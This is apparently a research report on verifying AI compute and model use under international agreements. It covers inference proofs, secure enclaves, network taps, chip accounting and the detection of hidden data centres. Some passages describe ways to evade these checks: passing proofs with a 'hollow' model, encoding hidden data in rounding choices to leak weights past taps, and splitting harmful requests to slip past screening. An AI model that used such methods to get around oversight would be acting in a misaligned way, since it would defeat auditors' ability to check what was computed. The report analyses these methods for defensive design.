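|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per pass | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one answer, by sampling | Designed to, but the proof of secrecy is incomplete |

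Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Solberg intends them for open-weight models, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

A 70-fold overhead rules out proving every answer, but an auditor needs only a sample. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 299 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 46 minutes. By default, each FlashProve proof covers only the next token after the text, and only if the model always picks the most likely token. Another option checks every token of a stored answer, but against a looser standard. Sable covers the whole answer, including the random choices of tokens and the point where the model stopped.

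For a sampled audit, the speed of the proofs may now be a smaller problem than their arithmetic. Like the proofs of training, Sable and FlashProve use a whole-number version of the model. According to Solberg, the most likely token in FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit original's at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions in two sets of text, and Sable's differs at 13.7 per cent. At 6.8 per cent, a 500-token answer would contain 34 such positions on average, so an honest operator that served the original could not prove many of its answers exactly. It could instead serve everyone the whole-number version, which scored less than two percentage points lower on standard exams for two of the three models Solberg tested.

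Song tries to prove statements about the original arithmetic. The operator commits to the intermediate values computed for a real answer, and the proof checks that a random sample of steps is correct within a set rounding error. In a test on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the system accepted an honestly computed answer and rejected 13 kinds of cheating, including quantized weights and a changed hidden prompt. But its default settings guarantee detection only if about half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. Lowering that threshold to a tenth takes 6.6 times as many samples, and proving time grows roughly in proportion. Even at the default settings, a proof takes about 100 times as long as generating the answer, so Song suggests proving at most one answer in a hundred.

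A valid proof also doesn't show how much computing the operator did. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, found that an operator with secret weights can pass such proofs with a "hollow" model, which needs far less computing than its declared size implies. Valid proofs alone therefore don't justify subtracting the declared model's full computing from the site's total, because the operator might have used the difference for something else. The finding doesn't apply when the auditor can tie the commitment to a known reference model. A proof of inference is useful only if it refers to the same weights that evaluators tested or whose training the auditor checked.

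### An approved model with a forbidden purpose

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists rules that the United States and China might agree on. One would require approval for every AI system before use, even inside the company that made it. Another would ban certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping unapproved users with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The overview treats using an approved model for a banned purpose as the hardest violation to detect. It argues that a verification system that could detect this could also detect unapproved models and hidden training.

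Confirming what a model is being used for is difficult partly because the same computation can serve different purposes. A model that explains a software flaw does the same arithmetic for an engineer who will fix it as for a criminal who will exploit it. The auditor has to infer the purpose from who asked, how often, and what the text contained.

| Evidence | What it can show about purpose | What it reveals about users | What it misses |
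|---|---|---|---|
| Usage log without the text | Unusual patterns, such as thousands of accounts active at the same moments | Working hours, habits and the size of a business | What anyone asked |
| Customer identity check | Whether a banned or unapproved party has an account | Legal name, owners and a link from both to the activity | Front companies, stolen accounts and approved customers with bad intentions |
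| Automated screening of text | Whether a request resembles a banned use | Everything the user typed, at least to the software | Disguised requests and harmful tasks split into harmless parts |

A small random sample works well for confirming the model's identity but is likely to miss rare misuse. If one conversation in 100,000 is forbidden, the auditor would need to sample about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance of including a forbidden one. Software therefore has to screen every conversation, and most of its alarms will be false, as in the search for hidden training.

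Suppose the operator handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are forbidden, and its software flags 90 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 90 forbidden conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so people who review every alarm will read more than 100 innocent conversations for each forbidden one. A second automated check that kept 90 per cent of the correct alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones would leave 81 forbidden conversations and about 100 innocent ones for people to read, which is much easier to justify.

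Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. A propaganda campaign might ask for 50,000 comments supporting a pension reform, none of them suspicious alone. The auditor has to group requests by account, and perhaps accounts by owner, to notice the campaign. Grouping reveals more about every customer than screening single requests would, because a long history can expose someone's health, politics or business plans even if no single question does.

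How far the auditor can rely on this evidence depends on who is misusing the model. When a customer breaks the rules, the operator may be willing to help, and it already has the logs and account details. When the operator is a state using its own model for a banned operation, it can create fake accounts and turn off the screening software, because it controls both. The auditor then needs its own evidence of the model's inputs and outputs.

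The overview proposes a way to get that evidence without sending users' conversations to a foreign government. The operator would keep the recorded traffic in its own data centre and give the auditor only hashes. Approved software on an isolated computer there would examine the text of a random sample and release only an answer in an agreed format, such as whether it found a banned use. Both sides would still have to agree on what the software looks for, because a search for "influence campaigns" could easily become a search for dissidents.

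*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes verifying the model with the same techniques that hide prompts from the operator. For one pass through a 7-billion-parameter model, its method was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge system in its comparison, though with weaker guarantees. However, hiding the prompts also prevents the operator from screening them for banned uses.

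### What totals alone can test

Some claims about use don't require anyone to read a conversation. If the auditor trusts the underlying records, totals are enough to test whether:

- a customer stayed under a limit on tokens or chip-hours;
- the operator served accounts registered in a banned country;
- the operator kept an agreed share of its chips for inference;
- an internal-only model had any outside users.

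Even totals can expose people if the groups are small. A count of requests about one rare disease from one small town may identify a patient, so the operator should merge small groups or withhold their counts.

Totals can't show that nobody used the model for a banned purpose. The propaganda campaign would be half a per cent of the day's conversations, and the total would look the same if every conversation had been about homework. According to the overview, coarse measures such as training FLOP and the split between training and inference are also too uninformative to enforce rules on approved models and banned uses.

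A report that the screening software flagged nothing is also ambiguous, because the software may have failed. The auditor can test the software without reading any user's text by sending forbidden requests through ordinary-looking accounts. If the software flags all of 299 varied test requests, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of requests of that kind. The test works only if the operator can't recognise the test accounts, and the result doesn't extend to ways of disguising requests that the auditor didn't try.

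## How can records be protected from forgery without exposing secrets?

Most of the checks described so far depend on a record the operator could forge or a computer both sides trust. The operator could settle many doubts by giving the auditor its weights, code and customers' conversations, but the auditor could then copy them.

Cryptographic commitments solve part of this problem. Once the auditor has a record's hash, the operator can't change the record unnoticed. But a hash could reveal a short record, such as a chip count, because the auditor could hash every number up to 20,000 and look for a match. To prevent this, the operator would add a long random number to the record before hashing it.

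But a hash doesn't prove that the record was true when it was hashed. If an operator invents a log and hashes it immediately, the false log will still match its hash. The auditor therefore needs the hash to come from a mechanism that observes the work as it happens and that the operator can't alter. A mechanism must also open and check a sample of the records later, without revealing them to the auditor. Engineers have proposed doing both jobs inside the AI chip or with separate equipment around it.

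### Security features inside the chip

Recent AI chips already have some of the necessary features, because cloud customers wanted assurance that nobody else could read their data. With secure boot, a chip runs only firmware whose signature it can verify with keys the manufacturer fused into it. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, keeps code and data secret while the chip works on them. It encrypts its contents in the machine's main memory with a key that the processor creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops.

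Attestation lets users verify that their software is running unmodified in a genuine enclave, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), by Trask, Messing and colleagues, describes how an attestation report works. Each layer of software hashes the next before starting it, so the hashes cover everything from the firmware to the application. The processor signs the hashes, and the manufacturer's certificate shows that the signature came from a real chip. The report also includes a fresh random number from the user, as in a location check, and a public key that the enclave has just created. Only the enclave can read what users encrypt with that key.

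A list of hashes means little unless the user knows which software produces them. Trask and colleagues therefore want the software to be built from public source code, so that anyone can rebuild it and get exactly the same hashes. The software also has to be secure. If it allows remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the processor has signed the report.

### A safety test that keeps both sides' secrets

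Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, show how an auditor could use an enclave to test a model without seeing its weights, while the developer never sees the questions:

1. The auditor agrees the test code and questions with a regulator.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image. It creates a pair of keys and publishes an attestation that includes the public one.
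3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts its weights for the enclave, the auditor encrypts its code and questions, and both upload them.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the enclave.
5. The test produces a single overall result. The enclave signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.
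6. When the developer later serves the model, it loads the weights into another enclave, which compares their hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each customer gets a signed statement linking the answer to the tested model.

The last step guards against an operator submitting one model for testing and serving another. It covers only answers that come from such an enclave, so it can't rule out that the operator is running a different model on other chips.

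Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no GPU, so it produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. At those speeds, 300 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 23 hours in the enclave and 12 minutes on the GPU. Each token cost about 48 times as much in the enclave.

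The model's weights also had to be stored in 4 bits to fit into the enclave, and the model's score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent. The design can attest that the smaller model came from the full one, but the two may still behave differently, including on the safety questions, so an auditor should test the version that customers will use.

### The pilots of 2026

Enclaves on GPUs remove most of the slowdown. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave with one H100. Its partners were the Singapore AI Safety Institute; AVERI, an institute for AI auditing; MLCommons, which makes benchmarks; and OpenMined, which supplied the software for submitting and approving code. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the evaluators couldn't see the weights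 and Google couldn't see the prompts. Some of the prompts came from an MLCommons reserve that no model had processed before. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a similar trial in 2024 that tested only an old public model on five sample questions.

The hardest problem in the pilot was reviewing the code. Both sides should approve everything that runs in the enclave, because a hidden instruction could copy the prompts out, but a developer's inference code is also a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only operations from an agreed list. Adding two tables of numbers would be on the list, since it can't send data anywhere. This wouldn't work for Google's code, which relied too heavily on Google's own functions, and rewriting it would have taken too much engineering work for the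 project. AVERI went ahead knowing that it couldn't inspect all the code.

AVERI also had to trust Google more than the design intends. Enclaves protect users on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer won't collude. In the pilot, Google owned the model, provided the cloud, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the operating system's hashes, because each build uses private signing keys. The arrangement probably protected well against test questions leaking by accident into later training, which was its main purpose, but it would have been much weaker against a company determined to read the questions.

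In a June 2026 trial, Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, examined the internal values of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in enclaves on eight H200s. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclaves, report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026) that the enclaves added 33 to 38 per cent to the running time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary inference.

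The difference comes from how the examination tool works. A GPU normally replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each token, but the tool has to copy out values at every layer, so the CPU sends the instructions one by one. This creates much more traffic for the enclave to encrypt. In one set of measurements, running without the recording lengthened a task from 0.45 to 1.59 seconds before any encryption, and the enclave raised that to 2.11 seconds. Most of the delay therefore came from inspecting the model rather than from the enclave.

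An auditor with this much access could also try to smuggle the weights out in pieces by disguising them as results. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that gives auditors useful signals without exposing the raw weights, and a controlled exit that limits how much information they can extract.

### Where enclaves are weakest

The eight-GPU trial shows that enclaves can now span several GPUs, although Ansari wrote in April 2026 that they couldn't yet. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system encrypts the data passing among 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in one rack. The declared training run at the hypothetical site would fill 167 such racks, so the links between racks would need protection too. Support for confidential computing also varies between manufacturers. elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that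 Google's TPUs did not yet have it, which matters because big developers increasingly use several kinds of chip.

Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that physical attacks published in 2025 weakened confidence in the enclaves of Nvidia, AMD and Intel. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that manufacturers have been giving up resistance to such attacks to keep enclaves fast. This may be reasonable for a cloud customer, because the cloud company guards the building and has a reputation to protect. But when an auditor checks an operator that owns its data centre, the party under suspicion has unsupervised access to the machines.

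Attestation is harder between rival states because it depends on the manufacturer's keys. A Chinese auditor is unlikely to accept an American company's signature as proof of what an American data centre did. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test in enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But every enclave then holds a copy of the weights and the test questions, and a flaw in any one enclave can leak them.

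### Recording traffic outside the chips

The alternative is to monitor what enters and leaves the data centre, without trusting the chips. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that sits on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It sends the auditor hashes of everything that passes through, and the operator must later produce the data behind any hash the auditor picks. An undeclared job could still run inside, but its results would have to leave through the gateway and would become part of the record.

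The gateway must prevent either side from using it to send secret messages. Internet traffic contains many values that the sender can choose freely, such as the starting number of a connection, and an operator could use them as a code. The gateway therefore overwrites them with random numbers. Whoever chose those numbers could also hide a message in them, so the operator and the auditor each commit to a number, reveal it, and combine the two so that neither can control the result. The gateway also holds data briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between packets can't carry a code.

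The operator's main fear is that the auditor's hashing device will send out more than hashes. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator a copy of the device's output, so the operator can recompute the hashes and compare them. The operator's own equipment then retransmits the hashes, which removes any signal hidden in the timing or the light. A second splitter lets the auditor confirm that the operator hasn't changed them. Each side relies on its own electronics and on the splitters, which both sides can inspect.

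The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Checks that tolerate rounding error let the operator vary some of the words, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the hypothetical operator's 7,000 serving chips could leak 1.4 million bits a second in the worst case. Sending out a secretly trained model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 53 days at that rate. Exactly repeatable inference would remove most of this leak. The operator could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in where they cut answers off, but a site with 200,000 chips would leak only about 1,000 bits a day this way, which is enough for a password but far too slow for a model.

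### One record, from the tap to the verdict

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, combines such taps with a facility for checking the records. Suppose a customer sends the hypothetical operator a question:

1. The question enters a group of a few hundred chips, and the answer leaves over the same link. A tap hashes all the bytes that pass, in fixed groups, without knowing where one message ends and the next begins.
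2. The hashes travel to both sides, which store them and note the time. The tap adds no time stamp of its own, because the last digits could carry a message.
3. The operator keeps the text and writes a manifest stating which hashes belong to which question and answer.
4. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed facility inside the operator's data centre.
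5. The operator supplies the matching bytes, along with the details needed to repeat the calculation, such as the weights and software version.
6. At least three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, separately check the hashes, re-run the model and screen the text for banned uses.
7. If the clusters agree, a short result goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, it can be just the list of hashes that the auditor asked about. Otherwise it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

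If the operator can't produce the bytes, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the two sides investigate. If the clusters disagree, no result leaves. A dishonest cluster could still cause disagreements on purpose, and each one would leak one bit to an accomplice outside. The two sides would therefore agree in advance how many disagreements to tolerate.

Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which neither side may be able to make for itself. The overview describes a design in which ordinary, untrusted chips do the heavy arithmetic and a much simpler trusted device checks the result. The fast chips receive the question but not the operator's claimed result, so a rigged chip cannot copy that result and can pass the check only by doing the calculation.

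Nuclear inspectors have used a similar idea in systems such as CIVET, which measure the radiation from a warhead but release only a yes or no, so the host country doesn't have to reveal the weapon's design. An AI facility is harder to build because it needs far more complex computers. The overview cites three decades of attempts to make electronics that both sides in a nuclear treaty could trust, none of which succeeded with anything beyond very simple chips.

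Training is harder to monitor than inference because either the group of chips behind the taps would have to include the whole cluster (12,000 chips in the hypothetical case), or the auditor would have to sample the very fast links between the chips.

Honest operators can also produce mismatches. If honest re-runs failed once in 10,000 times (a figure chosen for illustration) and the auditor checked 3,000 records a day, an honest operator would fail a check about twice a week. One commenter on the overview argues that a cheat could hide among such errors until the auditor learned to ignore them, and that the problem is worse when software has to judge whether a text breaks the rules. The overview proposes measuring the usual errors beforehand and agreeing on a procedure for investigating the rest. It doesn't yet specify that procedure, and without one, random sampling deters cheating much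 less than the formulas suggest.

### A guard on every chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip, or a few together, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" could read all the data and instructions passing between the chip and the outside world, then sign statements about the chip's work. Processors on thousands of chips could add up their records to confirm, for instance, that a training run stayed below a FLOP limit, without revealing the exact total. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

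The processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. It might block a large training run from continuing until the model had passed a test, or allow a model to run only on approved chips.

In a 2025 report, Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed drawing the boundary around a whole cluster instead. Cankaya and colleagues, who built on the proposal for their gateway, summarise it as a "digital perimeter" that commits to the cluster's traffic. Enclosing each chip gives the auditor more detail, including the traffic between chips during training, but the hypothetical site would need 20,000 enclosures, or 2,500 if each held eight chips. A cluster boundary needs far less equipment, but the auditor has to infer what happened inside from the traffic that crossed it.

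| | What each side has to trust | Can it use existing chips? | Cost | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclaves in AI chips | The chip's manufacturer, and that nobody attacks the machine physically | Some, including H100s | Inference about 5–7% slower | On sale; audit pilots completed |
| Taps and a sealed facility | Its own computers, and parts simple enough to inspect | Yes | Goal of under 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally 1% | Many of the parts exist, but not the whole |
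| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | The open design, the factory and the enclosure | Some versions | Effect on speed unknown | Needs research and development |

The cost goal for taps is based on the overview's judgement of what would be politically acceptable, not on a budget. For the hypothetical operator, 1 per cent would equal the price of 200 H100s.

### How long it would take

The 2026 pilots show that a company can already arrange a confidential test of one model with an auditor it has some reason to trust. Trask and colleagues say the main delays now come from legal agreements and code review, not from slow hardware. Ansari thinks enclaves need research before regulators could rely on them for AI workloads. The two views are compatible because AVERI chose to accept gaps in its pilot that a regulator facing a hostile operator couldn't accept.

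Ansari cites an estimate that built-in meters that count a chip's FLOP would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on the rules they can support.

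The overview's design requirements are that the equipment take weeks or months to install and use parts already on sale. Much of the engineering remains to be done. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to build a demonstration gateway in a few months. Their simulation handled 39 million bits a second, about 2,600 times too slow for one ordinary data-centre link, though other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at full speed. Nobody has yet tested the complete gateway or the sealed facility against skilled attackers.

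Much of the disagreement is about whether two rivals could trust the same chip. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design and have all parties monitor the supply chain. The overview urges researchers to give such chips a low priority, because a factory can alter a chip's materials in ways that are almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Even with a published design, the auditor still has to show that the finished chip matches it, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

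The case against relying on a shared chip is stronger for now, because splitters and separate computers avoid the problem, which is still unsolved. But they shift much of the burden to physical security. Guards and sensors must ensure that no cable, radio signal or power line carries data around the taps, and the sealed facility can tolerate almost no leaks because it holds weights and conversations. Baker and colleagues would build several independent layers, including taps, power sensors and features built into chips. They expect that operators could bypass the technical layers until there has been substantial progress.

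### Surveillance, shutdown and concentrated power

Hardware that can prove what a chip is doing could also help a government watch people or control who can use computing power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that careless designs could increase state surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. It calls for limits on who may see the information this hardware produces and what they may do with it.

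Designers have proposed several limits. Baker and colleagues' scheme leaves out small-scale computing and would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. The facility described in the overview can refuse to run software unless both sides have signed it. Petrie and colleagues want all parties to be able to inspect the guarantee processor's design. They keep the mechanism that responds to tampering separate from the processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

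That separation doesn't rule out a remote shutdown. To keep security up to date, the guarantee processor in the same design could block its chip unless it receives a firmware update about every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then stop every chip within about three months by withholding them. An expiring licence would have the same effect. Ansari describes one proposal in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1 per cent of normal performance, and expects many states to reject any system that gives one party this power.

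Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could control the rules. If five states shared control and all had to approve each update, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing, but if only three had to approve, those three could impose a rule on the other two. Governments could avoid much of this risk by using the hardware only to verify claims, which Petrie and colleagues' design allows, and leaving penalties to courts and diplomats. They would then lose the ability to stop a dangerous training run automatically, which is the main attraction of enforcing rules in hardware.

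Taps without an off-switch are safer in this respect, but they create a privacy risk. The operator has to keep the traffic, including customers' conversations, for as long as the agreement requires, and auditors can search old records with new software, which the overview counts as an advantage. Two governments might both agree to search for dissidents. The cryptography would not prevent this, because the software needs only the governments' signatures. An agreement could set a short deadline for deleting the text and require every search program to be published before it runs, but whether governments complied would depend more on law and politics than on the hardware.

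## How would an auditor find computing that nobody declared?

An auditor could account for every chip-hour at the hypothetical operator's data centre and still miss the 5,000 H100s that might be in a subsidiary's warehouse. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 58 days. In arms control, a declaration is correct if its items are as described and complete if it leaves nothing out, a distinction Parshall applies to AI chips. Checks on known sites mostly test correctness.

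### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and confirmed that Iraq still had the nuclear material it had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors didn't visit and at sites it had never declared. The scale of the secret programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to the whole country and governments passed them intelligence, some of it from a defector.

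States that accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, adopted in 1997, must also report related work, such as making centrifuge parts, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. Wasil, Reed and colleagues note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that the agency also routinely uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections.

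An auditor has to look for undeclared computing through evidence such as sales records, heat, electricity use and accounts from people who know about the site. Computing leaves no residue like the particles from uranium enrichment, which inspectors can pick up with a cloth.

### Comparing production with the register

Hardly any companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging they need, three firms make their high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An auditor with access to the factories could therefore count the chips as they leave:

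missing chips = chips made − chips registered − chips known to be destroyed

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's public figures to estimate how many chips such an account would leave unexplained. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 per cent) to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unexplained. Locating the chips is harder than identifying their owners. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 per cent of the chips.

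Even a one per cent error matters, because one per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, ten times the hypothetical operator's declared fleet. If those chips were all as fast as H100s, they could repeat Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI lists, in 72 days.

Even when the chip count is accurate, the recorded buyer may not be the real one. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, from TSMC. If each die had gone into its own Ascend 910B, a Huawei processor about a third as fast as an H100, together they would match more than 600,000 H100s. Ownership records can mislead too. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that both companies are Chinese-owned.

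For chips sold before a registry existed, the auditor depends on old sales records and what owners choose to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for old ones only when the agreement starts, because the hidden stock can't grow. That stock should become less useful as its chips fail and fall behind newer ones.

Production outside the monitored supply chain would undo this. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently hide a factory capable of making frontier chips. They propose halting production at any factory where inspectors can't track the output. If a state with its own chip industry refused, the auditor would have to rely on the state's own count of the chips made. Stockpiled parts are another problem. According to IFP, Huawei bought a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took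 effect in December 2024.

### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Export controls show how far a chip account can be from balancing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's total computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on chips for sale in China:

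| Estimate | Evidence | Largest uncertainty | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Indictments and press investigations | Share of smuggling that anyone detects | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | Reporters' accounts of sellers and deals | Number of sellers and how much each sells | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | Both | Both | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

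Epoch AI started its diversion estimate from allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. If all the allegations were true, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply a total of 375,000, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply 3 million. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

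About nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Megaspeed figure is the difference, about 50,000 GPUs. These are unaccounted for, but that doesn't prove they are in China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none are.

An estimate for the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, well within Epoch AI's range. Both estimates borrow from earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

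C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for documented cases instead. In September 2026 it described three routes:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.
- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
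- Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, has an opaque web of owners who may have ties to China.

The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would have contained about 450 chips, so the first two routes together account for less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total. The findings are good evidence of how chips reach China, but little evidence of how many do.

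Smugglers can also hold chips at an approved address temporarily. 정 (2026), in *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나*, summarises a *Financial Times* investigation of Megaspeed. In late 2024, BIS found advanced chips still in their boxes at the company's Malaysian facility, and took this as a sign that the chips might be going to China. The chips could have passed a check of serial numbers alone.

None of these totals includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing.

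Suppose China joined an agreement and declared 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The declaration would match Epoch AI's median estimate, but if the true number were 1.6 million, 940,000 would still be hidden. If China had only 290,000 and declared them all, an auditor who relied on the median would suspect it of hiding 370,000. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether a declaration is complete. An auditor can use its upper end to decide how large a hidden project to search for, but needs other evidence before accusing anyone.

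### From chips to megawatts

Large numbers of chips need a lot of electricity, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Parshall's figures allow a conversion in three steps:

1. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip. The chip itself accounts for 0.7 kW, and the rest powers other processors, memory and fans.
2. Real jobs draw about 80 per cent of the rated power, so the server uses about 1 kW per chip.
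3. Cooling adds between 30 and 110 per cent. Parshall assumes 60 per cent, which gives 1.6 kW per chip.

The hypothetical operator's 20,000 declared chips would therefore draw 32 MW. The 5,000 hidden ones would draw about 8 MW, or between 6.5 and 10.5 MW depending on the cooling. Scher and Thiergart give about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, but that is the servers' rated power without cooling. They report that the computing chips can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, an 8 MW site in three years could do four times as much computing as one today.

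### Satellite images and building permits

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment:

| H100-equivalents | Power, with cooling | What an analyst would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1.6 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
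| 100 | 160 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

The limit on satellite detection comes from one test of an image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to fix the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. Still, an auditor shouldn't count on satellites to find the warehouse with 5,000 chips.

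Satellite images have exposed secret projects, including 320 new missile silos that independent researchers found in China in 2021 (Korda, *Eyes in the Sky*, 2026). Silos are easier to recognise than data centres, which can look like warehouses or factories. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images promising because the heat from chips is difficult to mask, but factories also give off heat. Even a correctly identified data centre may have nothing to do with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide.

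Building permits and company documents can help identify the owner and purpose of a site. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on these records alone and recommends satellite images as an independent check. Smaller sites leave fewer records and employ fewer people, so this evidence becomes weaker at about the same site sizes as satellite images do.

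All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a state hiding a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s could do 3.1×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

### Electricity records

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall studied clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that a draft treaty by MIRI would leave unregistered. Such a cluster draws about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American homes. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW, but most of them use much less power at night. Of 796 metered buildings that averaged over 50 kW, only six typically ran at more than 90 per cent of their peak. If the same share applied to all 492,000 US buildings of that size, inspectors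 would have about 3,700 to investigate, although a national model of the building stock suggests the number is below ten.

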